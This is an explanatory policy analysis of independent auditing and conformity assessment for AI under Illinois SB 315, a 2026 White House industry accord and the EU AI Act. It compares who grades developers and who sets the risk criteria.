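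Illinois SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The legislature passed it by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit requirement part of a shift from transparency to verification.

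The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", but it names no outside safety standard. The section requires a developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework. The auditor can also check some fixed duties directly against the statute, such as publishing a report with each new model. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which govern how auditors work, not how safe a model must be.

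Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model makes a novice five times as likely to succeed at a dangerous biological task. In 2028 its best model makes success four times as likely, so the developer adds no safeguards, and the auditor finds that it complied. In 2029 the developer raises the threshold to ten times and publishes its reasons. Its next model makes success seven times as likely, and the auditor again finds that the developer complied. Both audits could be honest and thorough, even though the original framework would have required extra safeguards for the second model.

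A developer can choose to adopt an outside standard. Its framework must describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards, and if the developer promises there to meet a particular one, breaking that promise is a violation. Because a vague framework is hard to violate, developers have an incentive to promise little. That incentive is probably weak, since fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

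The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. This assessment could reveal serious problems even at a company that follows its framework exactly. But the act again sets no criteria, so two auditors might judge the same controls differently.

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with specialists in frontier-model safety. These rules are useful, but Gujarat's old pollution audits failed even though they also limited how long a firm could audit the same plant. The Illinois act sets no such limit and doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's work.

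An auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The act doesn't state whether "materials" include the model itself, so an audit could consist mainly of reading documents and interviewing staff. The act also sets no minimum assurance level, as Brundage and colleagues use the term.

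The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but generally has to describe what it removed and why. It also sends the redacted copy to the state. If state officials ask for access to the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds, so officials might never see the full findings. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to have some of them. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report may not appear until well after January 2028.

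Illinois can instead accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent incident reports and third-party audits. The White House accord would be a poor candidate because its main commitments don't include reporting incidents to a government.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Later government statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI. The two-page accord describes four layers of oversight:

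1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering risks such as hacking and biological weapons.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and oversees the response.

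The third layer requires an outside auditor, but the company designs the controls the auditor assesses. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes publication. A signatory could therefore fulfil the accord without the public learning what its auditor found.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the resulting deadlines:

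| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The companies can thus hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the controls. An auditor hired this early could point out gaps in a draft standard, but would then be judging controls it had helped to shape. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

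The auditor's job also seems to have changed. In September, it was to assess whether a company's controls worked. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean testing the models directly, which would be more demanding than reviewing controls, or the wording could be loose. The same statement refers to "minimum internal standards", so even the minimum may differ between companies.

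Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In her example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and reviews controls it helped to design, and a customer might take the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality review.

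Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, similarly calls for rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest, since Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN sells audits. Rules that favoured accredited firms could bring them business and might exclude small research groups such as METR, which have more experience with frontier models. But their factual point is correct, and anyone can check it in the accord's short text.

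The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach. Trump called the industry accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

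The best argument for starting voluntarily is speed. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, whereas Illinois allowed almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit requirement. There are also no accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI yet, so a law that specified them now might entrench bad ones. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they acknowledged in the accord that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

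However, a trial run is useful to legislators only if they can see how it went. If the six audits stay private and follow six different internal standards, outsiders will learn little about which criteria work. The record of the earlier White House commitments is not encouraging, since Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what they looked for. The new promises are at least easier to check, because they set a deadline of 31 December for hiring an auditor.

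### The EU's two routes for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a power grid. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

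Article 43 of the act sets out two main routes. Under the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. Under the second, a notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation and issues a certificate. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

| System | Route | Planned start of the rules |
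|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | Internal control is an option if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven listed areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices | The procedure in existing product law, which often involves a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

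The biometric rule lets a provider avoid an outside evaluator if it applies detailed public criteria in full, so EU legislators treated a fixed standard as a partial substitute for independent evaluation. This substitution makes sense if the standard leaves the provider little discretion, but a car maker could meet a public emissions standard in the laboratory and still cheat on the road.

For the other seven areas, the provider assesses its own system, even if it doesn't use a harmonised standard. Without one, it applies the act's own wording, which requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The law is public and the provider can't change it, but one maker of hiring software might consider 80 percent accuracy appropriate and another might want 95. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in such details. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements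 that the standard covers, although an authority can still try to prove otherwise.

The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Such references normally name a dated edition, and when a new edition replaces it, the Commission can set a date on which the old one stops creating the presumption. This resembles the arrangement for encryption modules. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't create the presumption by itself.

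In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry, and by the end of that year the Commission had not published a reference to any standard for the AI Act. If the standards bodies don't deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity.

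The rules for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because the standards weren't ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 on the dates in the table. The delay gives providers time to learn the criteria before they have to meet them, but it also leaves people subject to AI hiring and credit decisions without these checks for longer.

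A provider that needs a notified body can generally choose which one, and pays for the assessment. This is the weakness of the old Gujarat audits and of European type approval for cars, though the AI Act sets rules on notified bodies' independence. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the Act instead assigns the assessment to a public supervisory authority, so the provider can't choose its assessor.

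Certificates last at most four years for the listed uses and five for products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. Providers will have to register most of the listed systems in an EU database that includes the declaration of conformity and any certificate. The public won't see the full technical file, and police and migration systems go into a restricted section.

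### The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Frontier models mostly fall under a separate part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and reduce the risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

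The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

The safety chapter requires qualified independent external evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own evaluations. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already undergone it. A developer can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early for suitable ones, for example through a public call, and found none, but it must then account for the added uncertainty. This second exception could become important because few people are qualified to do the work. It also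 gives developers some reason to offer evaluators unattractive terms.

External evaluators can measure a model's abilities, but signatories to the Code define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable. The Code has stricter rules on revisions than the American laws do. A developer that updates its framework has to record how and why, with a version number and a date. The Commission's AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model, including any reports from external evaluators. The public gets summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

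The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance if the developer's information is insufficient or a scientific panel has warned of a systemic risk. The developer doesn't choose these evaluators. This power resembles the American road-safety regulator's right to test any car, but AI developers can't yet tell in advance which capability results would count as a failure.

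### The instruments in the grid

The grid below sorts each instrument by who has to do the grading and who controls the criteria for acceptable risk.

| | The organisation's own criteria | Public criteria it can't edit |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation grades itself** | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act | EU internal control, with detailed criteria only where the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications |
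| **An outsider grades** | Illinois SB 315, from 2028; White House accord (voluntary); EU Code of Practice (voluntary, with exceptions) | EU notified-body route |

Only the notified-body route requires both an outside grader and outside criteria. Those criteria will be fairly general until the EU has harmonised standards or common specifications to go with them. The route also covers only certain biometric systems and regulated products. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model will certify its own tool, and that assessment won't cover whether the underlying model can break into a hardened network.
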